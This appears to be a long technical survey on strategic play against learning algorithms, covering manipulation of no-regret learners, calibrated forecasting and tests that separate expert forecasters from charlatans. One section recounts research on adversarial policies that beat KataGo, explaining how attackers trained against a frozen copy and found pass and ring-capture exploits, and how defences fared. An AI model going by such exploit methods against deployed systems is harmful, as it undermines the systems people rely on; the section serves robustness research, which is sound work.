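These results cover games that fit in a payoff table. In a Bayesian game, a player also has private information, such as a buyer's value for an item. In a sequential game, such as poker or bargaining, the players make several moves in turn. A strategy in these games specifies an action for every situation. A buyer with 20 possible values and 10 possible bids has 10^20 strategies.

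The guarantee would still hold if the learner treated every plan as a separate action, but the Blum–Mansour method would then need 10^20 copies. The shortcut of running a separate low-swap-regret rule for each possible value can fail. Mansour and colleagues found simple games in which a leader can still earn more per round than its Stackelberg value by changing its strategy.

Even defining swap regret is difficult here. Suppose a buyer bids high half the time, whether the item is worth 1 or 2 to it. It might be mixing "always bid high" with "always bid low", or "bid high only when the value is 1" with "bid high only when the value is 2". Both mixtures give the same bidding probabilities, but replacing one plan with another has different effects in the two cases.

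Arunachaleswaran and colleagues solve this with a measure they call profile swap regret. It starts from the average record of both players' joint behaviour, which is enough to calculate their average payoffs. It then divides the record into imaginary phases. In each phase, the leader and the learner each use one fixed strategy, and the learner's shortfall is how much more a best response would have earned. There are usually many ways to divide the record, and profile swap regret uses the one with the smallest average shortfall.

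They prove that a learner is non-manipulable in these games exactly when its profile swap regret per round tends to zero. If this regret is zero, the record of play is a mixture of phases in which the learner best-responds, and the leader earns at most its Stackelberg value in each. If the regret does not vanish, the leader can produce a record outside the set of all such mixtures. This set is convex, so a hyperplane can separate it from the record. The hyperplane defines payoffs for a leader that would earn more from this record than from any fixed strategy.

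Calculating the profile swap regret of a given record is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games. Yet Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a learning algorithm that keeps it low and needs only polynomial time per round. Against this algorithm, the leader's average advantage over its Stackelberg value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds.

The algorithm avoids the hard calculation by never measuring its own regret. It has to guard against every payoff function under which the leader's Stackelberg value is at most 0, but this set is hard to search, so it starts with a larger set that is easy to search. For each payoff function it considers, it looks for a strategy that would stop the leader from gaining. If it finds none, the function cannot belong to the smaller set, and the algorithm uses the failed search to remove it.

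A learner can use this algorithm only if it knows how its payoffs depend on both players' strategies and sees which strategies the leader used. A learner that sees only the payoffs its own options would have given has to meet a stricter standard called polytope swap regret. Mansour and colleagues have an algorithm for that standard, but its running time grows with the number of plans, so it is practical only when there are few possible types of private information.

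### Several learners facing one opponent

Sellers on an online marketplace may each use a pricing algorithm, while the marketplace's owner collects data on all of them and sets the rules. The owner is then a leader facing several learners. A leader facing a single low-regret learner can secure nearly its Stackelberg value by playing a fixed strategy, because the learner eventually best-responds to it. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives examples with two learners where this guarantee fails.

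In one of these examples, the leader has no choice to make. Two learners each earn 1 if they pick matching actions and 0 otherwise. The leader earns 0 if they settle on the first matching pair and 1 if they settle on the second. If both learners start with the first pair, they have no regret and never leave it. The leader therefore gets 0, although its Stackelberg value is 1 when the learners break ties in its favour. In another example, the leader earns 0 at every equilibrium between the learners, but they fall into a three-step cycle, still without regret, in which the leader loses an average of 1/3 per round.

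But a leader can also exploit the way several learners respond to the same history. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a leader can manipulate a group of learners even if each of them has low swap regret. Manipulation here means earning more than the leader would from its best fixed strategy against the same learners.

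In their example, the leader and two learners each pick 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 if it matches the leader, and the leader earns 1 if the learners pick different numbers. Both learners use the Blum–Mansour method with exponential weights. They see the same history, so they always have the same probability p of playing 1, but they make their random draws independently. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2.

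If the leader alternates between 0 and 1, neither number gets more than one round ahead. The learners keep p very close to 1/2, and the leader's average payoff is almost 1/2. No fixed strategy does as well. Even if the leader tosses a fair coin every round, one number usually gets ahead by chance, and both learners lean towards it and agree more often.

Collina and colleagues prove an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round, but it does not vanish as the game gets longer. The learners match the leader about half the time whether it alternates or tosses a fair coin, so the alternation does not hurt them.

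If the learners could share secret random numbers, they could act as a single player, and low swap regret for the group would solve the problem. But competitors may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues therefore designed a method in which the learners draw their actions independently.

The method is designed to bring the record of play close to a mixture of stable outcomes. In each of these, the leader uses a fixed strategy and the learners play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, so no learner could gain by changing only its own strategy. Every learner tracks how far the record has drifted from this target. Before each round, it computes a Nash equilibrium of an imaginary game in which the learners have their real payoffs and the leader earns more by increasing the drift. It then plays its part in that equilibrium.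 After T rounds, the distance from the target is at most √(2/T), or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. A further adjustment lets the leader reach every stable outcome with a fixed strategy, so it gains nothing in the long run by changing its play.

The learners need to know each other's payoffs, which competing sellers may be unwilling to reveal, but not the leader's. They must also all follow the same method. In a modified version, each learner compares its own payoffs with what it should earn and switches to the Blum–Mansour method if the others appear to have deviated. After switching, it still has low swap regret, but the group loses its protection.

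Computer scientists do not expect to find a polynomial-time method that computes a Nash equilibrium for every game. Collina and colleagues show that unless such a method exists, possibly a randomized one, no efficient method can protect a group of low-regret learners in every game. Their proof adds a third player, the leader, to any two-player game. The two original players become learners and keep their payoffs. The leader can either do nothing and earn 0, or name a learner and an alternative action and earn whatever that learner would have gained by switching to it.

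If the leader sees the learners' probabilities before each round, it can always earn as much as the most that either learner could gain by changing only its own strategy. Learners that keep the leader's average payoff close to 0 must therefore be close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. One could then find an approximate equilibrium of the original game by running the learners against this leader and picking a round at random.

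The result rules out an efficient method that works for every game, but some games have enough structure to avoid the problem. In repeated auctions of a single item, for example, researchers have found efficient bidding rules that stop the seller from earning more than it would by repeating the best single-round auction.

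## How much computing power exploitation takes

The steering plan against exponential weights (also called multiplicative weights) needs almost no calculation, since the leader plays one action for half the game and another for the rest. Finding the most profitable plan against the same learner is much harder. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come close to the best plan. With any such method, the leader's total in some games of T rounds falls short of the best plan's by about cT or more, where c is a fixed positive number. The leader in this result knows both players' payoffs, the learner's rule and the length of the game, so its only obstacle is the calculation.

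*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) extends the result to a wide range of mean-based learners and allows the leader to randomise in every round. Randomising makes it easy to compute the best fixed strategy to commit to, but finding the best strategy that changes between rounds is no easier.

### Activating and harvesting

The 2026 proof starts from a known hard problem, which is like inviting as many guests as possible to a party without inviting any two who are feuding. The proof turns each list of possible guests and their feuds into a game in which a profitable plan reveals a large group of compatible guests.

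The leader has one setup action, plus an "activate" action and a "harvest" action for each guest. The learner has a neutral action that always gives it a payoff of 0, a rewarding action for each guest, and several alarms. The leader gets a payoff of 1 only when it harvests a guest while the learner plays that guest's rewarding action.

Suppose there are ten guests, two of whom, Ann and Bob, are feuding, and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The table shows what happens if the leader tries to profit from both Ann and Bob.

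| Leader's moves | Total for Ann's rewarding action | Total for Bob's rewarding action | Total for the Ann–Bob alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds of setup | −100 | −100 | −150 |
| 150 rounds activating Ann | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| 50 rounds harvesting Ann | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| 150 rounds activating Bob | 0 | 50 | 150 |

Ann's rewarding action is ahead while the leader harvests her, so the leader earns about 50. When the leader then activates Bob, the alarm overtakes Bob's rewarding action, so the learner plays the alarm and the leader earns nothing from harvesting Bob. If Ann and Bob were not feuding, this alarm would not exist and the leader would earn another 50. Each guest also has an individual alarm, which stops the leader from earning more by activating and harvesting the same guest for longer.

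The leader therefore earns about 50 for each member of a compatible group. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can reliably tell guest lists with a large compatible group from lists where the largest such group is less than a hundredth of that size. A leader that could always get close to the best plan would provide such a method. Randomising does not help, because the proof includes a way to extract a compatible group from the total weight the leader has put on each action, even if the leader has spread every round over many guests.

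### What the hardness leaves open

These theorems offer a learner little protection in practice because they concern the worst case. Their proofs construct games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds.

Small games can be easy to solve. Exponential weights responds only to how often the leader has played each action so far. In the steering game, the leader has two actions, so over 1,000 rounds there are only about 500,000 combinations of round and count. A computer can find the best plan by working backwards through them. But with ten actions, there are more than 10^21 possible sets of counts after 1,000 rounds.

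The theorems also compare the leader's payoff with that of the best possible plan, which the leader may not need. In the steering game, the simple two-part plan gives the leader an average of about 0.9 more per round than its Stackelberg value. Assos and colleagues note that researchers have also found efficient, nearly optimal plans for certain kinds of auctions and contracts, including one that takes the full surplus from a mean-based buyer. Even in the hard games, where payoffs are up to 1, the shortfall that the 2026 theorem establishes is at most about 0.02 per round.

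A learner that wants reliable protection still needs low swap regret, which limits the leader's gains however much it can compute.

### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the leader can do nearly as well as possible without planning ahead. In each round, it calculates the learner's current probabilities and plays a best response to them, which earns at least its security value. Over the whole game, no plan can earn more than the total security value plus the learner's regret, so planning ahead can add at most that regret. In the earlier example with 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 303 in total.

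In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) studied how much of this extra amount, which they call surplus, a leader can collect. They distinguish two sources of surplus. Their results cover a family of learning rules that includes exponential weights. Each rule has a step size, η, which controls how strongly the learner reacts to past payoffs. In exponential weights, the learner plays each action with probability proportional to e^(η × the action's total past payoff).

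The leader earns passive surplus by playing its safe strategy throughout and profiting while the learner is still trying actions that do badly against that strategy. This surplus is proportional to 1/η and to the number of these bad actions.

Active surplus comes from the learner's reactions. In matching pennies, both of the learner's actions do equally well against a fair coin, so there is no passive surplus. Suppose the leader wins when the coins differ, and it alternates between heads and tails. After it shows heads, the learner becomes slightly more likely to play heads, so the leader gains about η on average by showing tails. The learner's totals are then equal again. The leader can repeat this every two rounds, so its surplus over T rounds is about ηT/2.

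The table shows both kinds of surplus over 10,000 rounds against a learner that uses exponential weights. The passive column is for a game in which one of the learner's two actions gives it a payoff 0.5 lower per round than the other when the leader plays its safe strategy.

| Step size | Passive surplus | Active surplus in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 687 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 498 |

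A small step size makes the learner lose more at the start, while a large one makes it lose more to alternation. The learner does best with a step size proportional to 1/√T, which keeps the total surplus proportional to √T. The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that alternation works in most zero-sum games with random payoffs, but the amount they can guarantee is tiny and shrinks with the sixth power of the number of cells in the payoff table.

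### Noise in the learner's totals

A real learner may have only rough estimates of what its actions would have earned, and it may shrink its step size over time. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) adds random errors to the learner's totals, which the leader cannot see. Its example is a goalkeeper who learns where to dive from imperfect reports about a kicker.

In the standard cases, passive surplus stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts, because the learner's step size shrinks over time. This holds even without noise. A learner that starts with large steps quickly abandons its bad actions, so it can avoid most of the passive loss.

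The leader still has two ways to gain. It can alternate as before, which earns an amount proportional to the sum of the step sizes. It can also exploit the mixture of actions the learner settles on, which may be unsafe when several actions do equally well against the leader's safe strategy. To do this, the leader shifts towards the best response to that mixture, slowly enough to keep the learner near it. This earns an amount inversely proportional to the final step size. If the step size shrinks like 1/√t, where t is the round number, each method earns a surplus proportional to √T over T rounds.

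Whether noise protects the learner depends on how the errors combine over time. If a fresh error replaces the old one each round, the shrinking step size makes the noise negligible. If the errors accumulate and the step size shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, the noise eventually pushes the learner towards a single action, and small changes in the leader's play no longer affect the learner much. In matching pennies, this reduces the surplus from alternation, but the surplus remains proportional to √T.

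### Learned advice about the learner

The leader in these results knows the learner's rule and usually its payoffs. A leader without this knowledge has to experiment, which can be very slow. To find out how a mean-based learner responds to a new strategy, the leader must play that strategy long enough to outweigh everything the learner has already seen. Against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds a leader needs to get near its Stackelberg value grows exponentially with its number of actions.

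Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, show that a leader with a good simulator of the learner needs only a polynomial number of rounds, including those played against the simulator. The simulator must have low regret, and the strategy the leader chooses by using it must be nearly as good as the true Stackelberg strategy. The result also excludes games in which some of the learner's responses are best only against a tiny range of leader strategies.

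A prediction of the learner's payoffs is much less useful to the leader when it is unreliable. Handina and colleagues prove that, in some games, no method can guarantee the leader, against every low-regret learner, both nearly its Stackelberg value when the prediction is accurate and low regret when it is not. When each player has two actions, the leader can often test the prediction by playing slightly to either side of the point where the learner should switch its response. In larger games, testing the prediction can take as long as finding a good strategy without it.

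An agent can therefore slow down a counterparty by keeping its payoffs and learning rule private. But this helps much less once the counterparty has a good model of the agent.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

An exploiter can succeed with far less computing power than its victim. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go is zero-sum, but KataGo does not learn from one game to the next, so no regret bound limits its losses and an attacker that finds a winning trick can keep using it.

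The attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, rather than against itself as KataGo had, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could run this network on any position but did not use its weights. They first trained their program against weak early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

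Wang and colleagues' first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attack lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the training against the patched version and found a different weakness. The new attack gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training the attack took 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

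The attacker also needed less computation than KataGo during play. It searched 600 positions per move and won 97 percent of games against the original KataGo searching 4,096, enough for KataGo to play well above human level. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

The attacking program loses to human amateurs at Go. It beats its target by specialising in that one opponent, much as a small model trained to negotiate can beat larger ones. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help.

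### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions from the ring attack to its training. By May 2023, the original attack lost all 50 games against a new version that used only a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against the same version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

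Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested KataGo's defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One of the other two alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was causing the blind spot. The table shows how often a newly trained ring attack beat each defended program when the program searched 65,536 positions per move.

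| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The attacker in the second row used 26 percent as much training computation as the program it beat. Another attack on the same program used less than 5 percent as much and won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096. More search also helped KataGo's December 2023 version. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, one ring attack won 65 percent of games against that version at 4,096 positions per move and 27 percent at 65,536.

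Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack on the December 2023 version, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, and training it took 6 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results do not show how vulnerable later versions are.

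Training a program to resist one known attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. But each defence worked mainly against variants the program had already seen, even though the variants look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy for one to counter.

Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks for training with less computing power, or training against a varied population of opponents. They also suggest updating the program while attackers are still learning to beat it, so that it is no longer a fixed target.

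## Calibrated forecasts and tests stronger than the forecaster

KataGo stayed exploitable partly because it did not learn between games. A forecaster that learns from every outcome can guarantee that its probabilities will be close to calibrated, even if an adversary with unlimited computing power chooses the outcomes. Probabilities are calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time.

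Human experts often miss this standard by a wide margin. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the political psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65 percent to rosy scenarios that came true 15 percent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak scenarios that came true 12 percent of the time.

### The calibration game

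In each of the game's T rounds, the forecaster names a probability of rain while the adversary decides whether it will rain, and then each sees the other's choice. The table shows a possible record after 100 days.

| Forecast | Days with this forecast | Rainy days expected | Rainy days observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

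The calibration error is the sum of the gaps, which is 5 here, or 0.05 per round. In symbols, it is

Σ_p | m(p) − p × n(p) |

where n(p) is the number of days with forecast p and m(p) is how many of those days were rainy.

A forecaster that follows a predictable rule cannot keep this error low. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe an adversary that predicts each forecast and makes it rain only when the forecast is 0.5 or lower. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5. Forecasts of the same value all miss in the same direction, so their misses cannot cancel out, and the error is at least 0.5 per round.

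Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that randomising solves the problem. Given enough rounds, a forecaster that randomises can make its expected calibration error per round arbitrarily small on every sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about the weather. As with regret bounds, the adversary may know the forecaster's method and the whole history, but not the current random draw. The first version of the paper appeared in 1991, and several journals rejected it on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

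### Hart's proof

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof from 1995. Suppose for now that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, including how it randomises. The forecaster can then calculate the true probability of rain after any history. It rounds this probability to the nearest of m evenly spaced values and announces it.

Rounding makes each forecast wrong by at most 1/(2m), so it adds at most T/(2m) to the total error. Chance also adds error. If the forecaster uses a value k times, the number of rainy days among those k days typically differs from the expected number by about √k. This error is largest when the forecaster uses all m values equally often, T/m times each, and it then totals about m × √(T/m), or √(mT). Hart's exact bound is half of that.

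Using more values reduces the rounding error but increases the noise. The two balance when m = T^(1/3), which gives a total error of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, m is 100 and rounding and noise each contribute at most 5,000, so the total error is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

The real forecaster does not know the adversary's strategy, but by von Neumann's minimax theorem it does not need to. The game is finite, because it has a fixed number of rounds, two outcomes and m possible forecasts. In a finite game where both players can randomise, if the forecaster has a good reply to each of the adversary's strategies, it also has a single strategy that is good against all of them. Hart points out that this kind of inference usually fails. For example, the fact that every child has a mother does not mean that one woman is the mother of every child.

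The proof shows that a good strategy exists without constructing it. Searching for it directly is infeasible, since with eleven possible forecasts and only ten rounds, the forecaster has 11^1023 deterministic strategies. But other proofs lead to practical methods. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, describes a method from 1999 that achieves the same T^(2/3) rate efficiently.

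### The best known rates

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains that a forecaster may do better by arranging for its errors to cancel than by announcing the true probability, rounded. Suppose it has rained on more than 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.30, and today's true probability is 0.28. Forecasting 0.30 anyway shrinks the excess by 0.02 on average.

Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, used this idea to improve on the T^(2/3) bound for the first time. They studied a game played on a row of cells, each standing for a small range of probabilities. One player points to an empty cell, and the other marks it plus or minus to show whether it has rained more or less often than forecast in that range. The second player can also erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to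 the right, because the forecaster now has a chance to offset those errors. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the lower the calibration error a forecaster can guarantee.

Their proof did not give the size of the improvement. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson found a better strategy for marking the cells and obtained a bound of order T^0.662942288 (*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*). Like Hart's proof, theirs relies on the minimax theorem and does not provide an efficient forecaster. A few months earlier, Zhang had built a polynomial-time forecaster that beats T^(2/3) by an unspecified amount. Its running time grows like T^3.5 × log T, which for a million rounds is on the order of 10^22 steps.

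Dagan and colleagues proved a lower bound. Over T rounds, an adversary can force an error of order T^0.54389, even if it fixes all the outcomes before the game starts. If we ignore constant factors, the lowest achievable error over a million rounds is between about 1,830 and 9,500.

This error measure treats 0.5 and 0.5001 as unrelated forecasts, so small random changes can make a forecaster that is calibrated at 0.5 look badly calibrated. Smooth calibration error avoids this by pooling nearby forecasts. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) cites a forecaster that needs no randomness under this approach. On every sequence of T rounds, changing its forecasts by a total of at most 2√T + 1 would make them perfectly calibrated, which is 2,001 for a million rounds. A bounded agent that cannot keep its random draws secret could still use this method.

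Ji and Gu, who developed their proof partly with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, show that no forecaster can improve on the √T rate. Their adversary makes rain more likely whenever it has already rained more than forecast. To close that gap, the forecaster has to overstate a probability that is already above one half, so its high forecasts turn out to be too high. Tossing a fair coin each day would not force this much error, because the forecaster could correct past errors with slightly biased forecasts.

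### Acting on calibrated forecasts

An agent can protect itself in a game by making calibrated forecasts of its opponent's moves and playing the best response to each forecast. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the agent has no swap regret, meaning it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

Calibrated forecasts also protect a learner from steering. In the steering game, the learner plays Right only after forecasting Up with probability at least 1/2. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the leader must have played Up in at least half of those rounds, so the leader cannot profit from them.

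Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, but the protection weakens gradually as calibration error grows. Suppose the actual frequency is r when the forecast is q, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Replacing q with r changes any action's expected payoff by at most the gap between them. An agent that trusts q can therefore underrate the best action by up to that gap and overrate another by the same amount, so its choice lowers its expected payoff by at most twice the gap. Averaged over all rounds, swap regret is at most twice the calibration error. Hart's forecaster has an error of 0.01 after a million rounds, which keeps swap regret below about 0.02.

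Conversely, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that if forecasts are not calibrated, there is always some decision in which an agent that trusts them has swap regret.

Many calibration errors do no harm. Hu and Wu consider a person who takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.5. If it rains on 20 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and on 80 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.6, the calibration error is 0.2 per round. The person loses nothing, because the correct probabilities would lead to the same choices.

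Hu and Wu use this to get faster rates. Suppose that over a million rounds a forecaster uses each of 1,000 values 1,000 times, and every value is off by about 0.03, so the calibration error is about 0.03 per round. Only the 60 or so values within 0.03 of the umbrella threshold can lead to a wrong choice, and a wrong choice loses at most about 0.06 on average. The average loss over all rounds is then at most about 0.004. Every decision with bounded payoffs is a combination of threshold decisions, so a similar bound holds for all of them. Hu and Wu's forecaster runs efficiently and keeps the swap regret of every agent with bounded payoffs to the order of (log T)/√T per round, which is lower than any forecaster can guarantee for calibration error.

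*Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) explains why this easier target can be met. Protecting every agent is as hard as keeping the squares of the calibration gaps small, and squaring shrinks small gaps.

These rates apply to yes-or-no outcomes. An agent whose opponent has many possible moves must forecast a probability for each one. According to *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026), the number of rounds needed for calibration can then grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. If the agent has only a few actions, it can instead use the Blum–Mansour method, which does not forecast the opponent's moves.

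An agent that relies on someone else's forecasts may want to check their record first, but this is difficult when forecasts rarely repeat. Bairaktari and colleagues give the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and never repeat. Because each forecast appears only once, it can be replaced in hindsight with the actual outcome, 0 or 1. Compared with those replacements, the forecaster appears to have an avoidable average squared error of at least 1/9, however long the record is. The agent can prevent this by rounding the forecasts before acting on them, so that each rounded value appears often enough to check.

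### A calibrated forecaster that loses every bet

Suppose the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and an agent forecasts 0.5 every time. Its forecasts are calibrated, because half of the outcomes are 1. Now suppose the agent also trades tickets that pay 1 when the outcome is 1, using its forecast as the price. A bettor who knows the pattern buys a ticket before every 1 and sells one before every 0, gaining 0.5 each time. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent loses 500.

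Foster and Vohra compare this forecast with two others for the same sequence. The last column adds what the bettor would win.

| Forecasts for 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Calibrated | Bettor's gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … | Yes | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … | No | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Yes | 0 |

The uncalibrated forecaster in the middle row loses much less than the calibrated one above it, because it has noticed the pattern.

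The swap regret guarantee does not help here because it covers decisions whose payoff depends only on the agent's action and the outcome, and a ticket's payoff also depends on which side the bettor takes. The agent could limit its losses by using exponential weights to choose between quoting a price and staying out, as the ticket agent does in the factoring example, but it would then stop trading rather than learn the pattern.

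Checking calibration within groups, such as odd and even rounds, would expose this forecaster, but the forecaster could still pass by forecasting 0.5 every time on the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Checking what happens after two zeros in a row would catch that. Foster and Vohra report that Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra found a forecasting scheme that eventually passes every such check that a computer program can perform. Even this scheme guarantees only that its forecasts will eventually match the outcomes so far, and they may still be far from the true probabilities of what happens next.

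### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Someone who pays for forecasts wants a test that distinguishes real experts from charlatans. A finite test passes or fails a forecaster based on the forecasts and outcomes over a fixed number of rounds. In this research, "Nature" is the process that produces the outcomes. A test passes the truth if a forecaster who announces Nature's actual probabilities will pass with high probability, such as 95 percent, whatever those probabilities are. A buyer needs this property to avoid rejecting real experts.

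Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a finite test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about Nature can also pass it. The second forecaster passes with 95 percent probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

A one-round test gives some idea of why. It could fail any forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability below 0.05. A forecaster who reports the true probability passes at least 95 percent of the time, but one who says 0.5 without knowing anything always passes.

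The general proof resembles Hart's. If the forecaster knew how Nature would choose its probabilities, it could announce the correct ones and pass the test. Nature gains nothing by picking at random from several sets of probabilities, because the mixture is another set that the forecaster could announce. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies, and a minimax theorem implies that the forecaster has a single strategy that works against all of them. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, note that the proof does not show how to construct this strategy.

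Keeping the test secret does not help the buyer. Foster and Vohra point out that a random choice among tests that pass the true forecast is itself a test that passes it, so the ignorant forecaster can prepare for the mixture.

Penalties do not screen out charlatans either. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a buyer who pays an expert for a theory and imposes a larger penalty if the theory fails the test. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to the expert and the penalty is a loss of 100. A real expert fails at most 5 percent of the time and so expects to gain at least 5. A charlatan using Sandroni's strategy can expect the same gain, so he will also accept the contract.

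Some tests avoid the theorem by requiring more information. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed one that no charlatan can be sure of passing, but it requires a complete theory in advance, including what the expert would have forecast after events that never happened. Sandroni and Shmaya found another for cases where the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. It requires an infinite record, and they show that no finite record is enough. In *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that tests can also separate experts from non-experts if the experts can gather further information.

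### Tests that take computing power to pass

Sandroni's theorem does not limit how much the ignorant forecaster can compute. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, construct tests that a forecaster with limited computation cannot pass without knowing something about Nature.

Their first test targets a particular forecaster that does not randomise. It works as follows:

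1. Build a troublesome sequence, one outcome at a time. In each round, run the forecaster on the sequence so far and add whichever outcome it considers less likely.
2. If the actual outcomes differ from this sequence at any point, pass whoever is taking the test.
3. If they match it all the way through, multiply together the probabilities that the person or program taking the test gave to each outcome. Pass if the product is at least 0.05, and otherwise fail.

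The targeted forecaster gave each outcome in the troublesome sequence a probability of at most 1/2. After ten rounds, the product of these probabilities is at most 1/1,024, so the forecaster fails if Nature produces that sequence. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities still passes at least 95 percent of the time, because it can fail only if the troublesome sequence occurs and its true probability was below 5 percent.

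The test takes somewhat longer to run than the forecaster, because it has to simulate the forecaster in every round. Fortnow and Vohra extend it to all forecasters with a given time limit by simulating them in turn, starting with forecaster 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Each time, the test chooses an outcome that the current forecaster forecasts as unlikely. Every forecaster gets as many turns as necessary, so they all eventually fail on the same sequence. For forecasters that randomise, the test picks the outcome that is more likely to receive a forecast below 1/2.

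This does not contradict Sandroni's theorem, because an ignorant forecaster with slightly more time can also compute the sequence that causes trouble. It predicts that sequence with certainty and passes the test if the outcomes match. If they don't match, every forecaster passes. Logical inductors have a similar limitation, since they must compute more than the traders they resist.

### The factoring test

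Fortnow and Vohra's second test is much faster than the forecasters it defeats. It reads the outcomes as the binary digits of a whole number, followed by a candidate list of its prime factors. If the list is wrong, the forecaster passes. Otherwise, the test computes the probability that the forecaster gave the list's digits after seeing the number, and the forecaster passes if this is at least 0.05.

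Suppose the number is 91 and the factors that follow are 13 and 7, which are 1101 and 111 in binary. A forecaster that gives 0.5 to each of these seven digits has given the correct factors a probability of 1/128, or about 0.008, and fails. (The full test also encodes how many times each factor appears.)

The true probabilities pass for the same reason as before. For any number, they fail only if the correct factors appear despite having had less than a 5 percent chance.

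An ignorant forecaster has to pass the test on every sequence, including those in which a very large number is followed by its correct factors. It must therefore give the factors of every number a probability of at least 0.05. Anyone could then factor a number by feeding it to the forecaster, drawing the following digits at random from its forecasts, and multiplying the results to check them. On average, this would take no more than about 20 attempts. If factoring is hard, no efficient ignorant forecaster can pass the test.

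The test only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime, which takes polynomial time, so a buyer with little computing power can catch a charlatan with much more. Fortnow and Vohra also built a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes NP, so these problems are at least as hard as any in NP.

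### Limits on Nature

Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, also limit Nature's computing power. They prove that if Nature runs in polynomial time, then for every polynomial-time test that passes the truth, some polynomial-time forecaster with no knowledge of Nature passes it with high probability.

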